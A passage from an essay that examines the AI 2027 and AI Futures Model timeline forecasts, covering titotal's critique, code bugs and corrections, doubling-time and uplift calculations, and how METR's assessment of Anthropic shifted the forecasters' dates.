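Uncertainty in the doubling time widens the range of forecast dates more than uncertainty in the threshold does, even though the top of the threshold range is 14,400 times the bottom. The shape of the trend affects the dates more than either.

### titotal's critique

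The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the forecast's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) and objected first to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve passes every threshold within 45 months, by about the end of 2028, whatever its starting value.

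A Reddit user tested how much the starting horizon affects the forecast by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This added 36 doublings, but the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulations didn't use the accelerating curve from the start.

titotal also complained that the starting horizon had no range, although METR's chart showed clear error bars. The table above suggests that this omission hardly mattered. Leaving out uncertainty about the acceleration was more serious. The simulation used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. With 5%, the wait in Lifland's median case would be 51 months, and with 15% it would be 28, so a modest range would have spread the accelerating runs over about two years.

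The data couldn't justify 10% over other values, or this kind of curve over others. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon before 2030, while the other had a horizon of only a few months by then. The critique ends with six curves, each with a story to explain why it might be right:

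| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

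The two fastest curves have already proved too fast. Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 hours at 80% reliability, but even Naam's high estimate, reconstructed from benchmark scores, put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. The other four curves are harder to rule out.

The forecast also uses the same median doubling time, 4.5 months, for both its exponential and accelerating curves. That is close to the current doubling time of 4.6 months in titotal's accelerating fit to the record, but an exponential fit to the same record doubles about every seven months. The forecast's exponential runs therefore assume that the recent faster growth will continue. At seven months per doubling, Lifland's 16.3 doublings would take 114 months instead of 73. The exponential runs don't represent METR's long-run trend, though a forecaster can reasonably prefer the recent rate.

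One complaint in the critique was that readers would mistake a fitted curve for an input to the simulation. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which put the date of matching the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges that the two forecasters had entered, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first claimed that the write-up left these ranges out, then withdrew the claim because a table did list them, but the complaint about the curve was still fair.

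Replacing the fitted range was sensible because that range reflected only uncertainty about the highest possible score. Lifland's own range was about five times as wide, so here judgement made the forecast more uncertain.

### The replies and the corrections

Lifland answered in the comments at the time. The longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) concedes several errors but defends the accelerating curve, arguing that the forecast should have given it more than 45% of the weight.

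Lifland argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon, as the nanosecond test does, should also lengthen the starting doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they should be much harder for a much weaker AI. With that adjustment, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years, and the test no longer gives an odd result.

The rule also makes measurement error matter more. Suppose the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes, so that one extra doubling is needed. In the original simulation, that doubling comes at the end, when doublings are fastest, and adds less than a month. Under Lifland's rule, it comes at the beginning and adds five months. According to the reply, adding uncertainty about the starting horizon wouldn't have a large effect. That is still true at five months, but less obviously.

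The most important correction came after titotal ran the forecast backwards and found that its code implied AI had slowed AI research in 2022 to about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI. That makes no sense. Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated AI's speed-up of research between the present, when it was a factor of 1.1, and the arrival of SC, when it would be 8.5. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. Fixing this bug alone moved the median nine months later.

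The group also made changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together with the corrections, these moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

That 27-month shift did not come from new evidence about AI. It is about as large as the spread that METR's 80% interval for the doubling time would produce over 16.3 doublings. A simulation cannot sample errors in its own code, so forecasters can allow for them only by using judgement to widen or move the range. Lifland had done so in April 2025, giving an overall median of 2030 when the two methods gave 2027 and 2028, partly because of a suspicion that factors missing from the models would cause delays.

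The group also found a mistake in a widely shared chart of the AI 2027 trend. Each doubling of the horizon was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. As a result, the chart that readers had been comparing new AI models with showed faster growth in 2025 than nearly all of the forecasting model's simulations.

### How the AI Futures Model uses the doubling time

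The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier methods on 30 December 2025. It still depends on METR's trend but treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with the gains from better algorithms.

A forecaster enters the present doubling time as a distribution, and each simulation draws one value from it. That value determines how much effective compute the next doubling needs. A second parameter sets how much more or less effective compute each later doubling needs. At Lifland's median of 0.92, each doubling needs 8% less than the one before. The simulation also draws a threshold for Automated Coder (AC), then calculates when the company will have enough effective compute to reach it.

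An estimate of the doubling time can be right today and still lead to the wrong date, because the doubling time can change. It will get longer if companies increase their computing power more slowly, and shorter if AI speeds up research.

With Lifland's parameters, the new model puts SC about five years later than the AI 2027 version did. Lifland attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI research before SC, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to the computing power that experiments need, and one to new parameter values. The group says it changed its views more because of these improvements to the model than because of the new evidence, and the date distribution from a single model can't include that kind of change.

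Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, reported how the AC date depends on the shape of the trend. With accelerating growth, the median was in 2029. With steady growth and the other parameters unchanged, AC arrived in 2034, or in 2030 if the doubling time was four months. In the METR note mentioned earlier, Thomas Kwa gave a wider range of AC dates, 2028 to 2050, from varying the acceleration parameter alone. The doubling time therefore matters a good deal if growth is steady, but a forecaster's view of acceleration can matter several times as much.

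Lifland then moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The 10th percentile was mid-2027. Lifland published the figures from before and after the adjustment, so readers can tell how much of the range comes from the model. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions.

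### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with AI 2027's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

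The scenario came out in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of that pace, the coder would arrive in roughly March 2028, at 75% in October 2027 and at 90% in May 2027. The date also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. The median over individual predictions was 84%, which would put the coder in July 2027. They considered the median a worse measure, partly because it gives more weight to categories with many predictions.

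They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. With that slowdown included, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The scenario fits that period into 2027.

The grade for time horizons depended on the curve used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached SC in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty chart. If 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the longest 80% horizon had grown from 15 minutes to about an hour since the forecast. Steady and accelerating curves barely differ after two doublings, so neither grade is much help in predicting later years.

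### The April and August revisions

In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. These figures closely follow METR's estimates for models since 2023, which were 165 days (5.4 months) on TH1 and 131 days (4.3 months) on TH1.1. Some of the change therefore came from measuring mostly the same models on more tasks, although the AI Futures Project also cites new models that stayed on the fast trend.

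Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one year because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The median date for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A simple calculation can separate the two changes. Suppose the 80% horizon was one hour in November 2025 and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last:

| Doubling time | Threshold | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
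| 5.5 months | 3 years | August 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | August 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | May 2028 |

This leaves out research automation and slower growth in computing power, but the first and last dates are close to Kokotajlo's medians. About 12 of the 15 months come from cutting the doubling time by a month and a half, which is only slightly more than the gap between METR's two suites.

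Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, with no such change in threshold among the listed reasons.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to rely less on time horizons. They explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC and that people disagree strongly about acceleration. They added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute AC needs. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers.

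If uplift is 1, AI makes no difference, so their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The number of doublings is log₂(19 / 1), or 4.2, which take 21 months and lead to May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
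| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | September 2028 |

The threshold was one of the worst problems with time horizons, but it now matters little. The biggest uncertainty is today's level of uplift. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The value of 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate uplift. These two values give dates two and a half years apart.

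The growth rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the period was above the company's trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to other researchers' opinions.

All three methods gave similar AC dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. Each method also supplies only the amount of effective compute that AC requires. The rest of the simulation is shared, so an error there would move all three dates together.

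The August forecasts, which assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, show how much of the range is judgement:

| AC forecast, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters had the same model and the same public evidence. The early ends of their 80% ranges are within five months of each other, but Lifland's range is 43 years wide and Kokotajlo's is just over three. This difference in width reflects how likely each forecaster thinks it is that something will stop the current trend, and it is too large for measurement error in the doubling time to explain.

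### METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence

By 10 November, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, as the biggest reason for the change.

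For the 11-week assessment, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

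That interval reflects only one method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

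METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project combined the two estimates to get an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. The next table repeats that calculation with other values, multiplying the increase above 1 by AI's share:

| Estimate of total pace | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
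| 1.4 (all companies) | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. Either the model was wrong or the estimate was too high. The group mostly concluded that the model was wrong, but given the figures in the table, the estimate could easily have been too high.

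Outsiders have little chance of settling the question because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can see METR's conclusion and how unsure it was, but they can't repeat the analysis.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the SAR date in several ways:

| Method | Central date for SAR |
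|---|---|
| Keep only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is based on fewer than one in 25 simulations, even for Kokotajlo. Those simulations are at the edge of the distributions the forecasters entered, where they had the least data to guide them. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most of the remaining simulations accelerated less suddenly.

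The methods also overlap. Several use data from Anthropic, and they depend on the same recent period of fast progress. The five dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 are therefore not independent forecasts, and their spread is not an 80% range.

The new evidence also conflicts in part with the group's own grading. In August the forecasters judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November they calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, since the August figure is an average of many measures and AI-driven acceleration is a single quantity. But in February the group had listed AI-driven acceleration among the measures behind schedule.

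### Measurement and judgement

The forecasters have arguably been more open than almost anyone else in the field. They have published a model that visitors can adjust, dated their revisions, paid critics and described their own bugs in detail. They acknowledge that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They defend the guesses by arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

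titotal replies that detail can make a guess look like a measurement. The first version had at least nine parameters and the METR record had 11 points, so the data couldn't determine most of them. A casual reader who saw the charts and the simulation code could easily think that the dates came from the data. The group has since added a warning that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgement. In its longer reply it admits that it had not tested how well the original model matched past data before publishing it, a check that would have exposed the bug.

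The April 2025 forecast does well on the audit questions about conditions and code, because it states its conditions at the top and its code is public. It does less well on which errors it sampled, because it held the acceleration fixed, and on sampling related inputs jointly. Lifland corrected the treatment of acceleration in May 2025. The correction moved the median by only a month, but uncertainty about acceleration mainly affects the width of the range, so the change in the median is a poor measure of the correction's effect.

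The revision test is of little use on the dates themselves. Lifland's range in December 2025 ran to 2085, so the starting variance is very large and a change of a few years is small by comparison. The chance of AC by the end of 2027 is better to test. Lifland's August percentiles put it at about 20%. Lifland later called SAR likely in 2027, which implies a chance of at least 50% for AC by then, because SAR comes after AC in the group's model. The squared change is therefore at least 0.09, compared with an expected total of 0.16 for all squared changes starting from 20%.

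Lifland's forecast therefore made more than half of its expected lifetime movement in less than three months. A coherent forecaster can move that much after one decisive report, but METR's report was far from decisive by its own account. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3, which implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.24. At that pace, the group's forecasts would have needed a much smaller revision.
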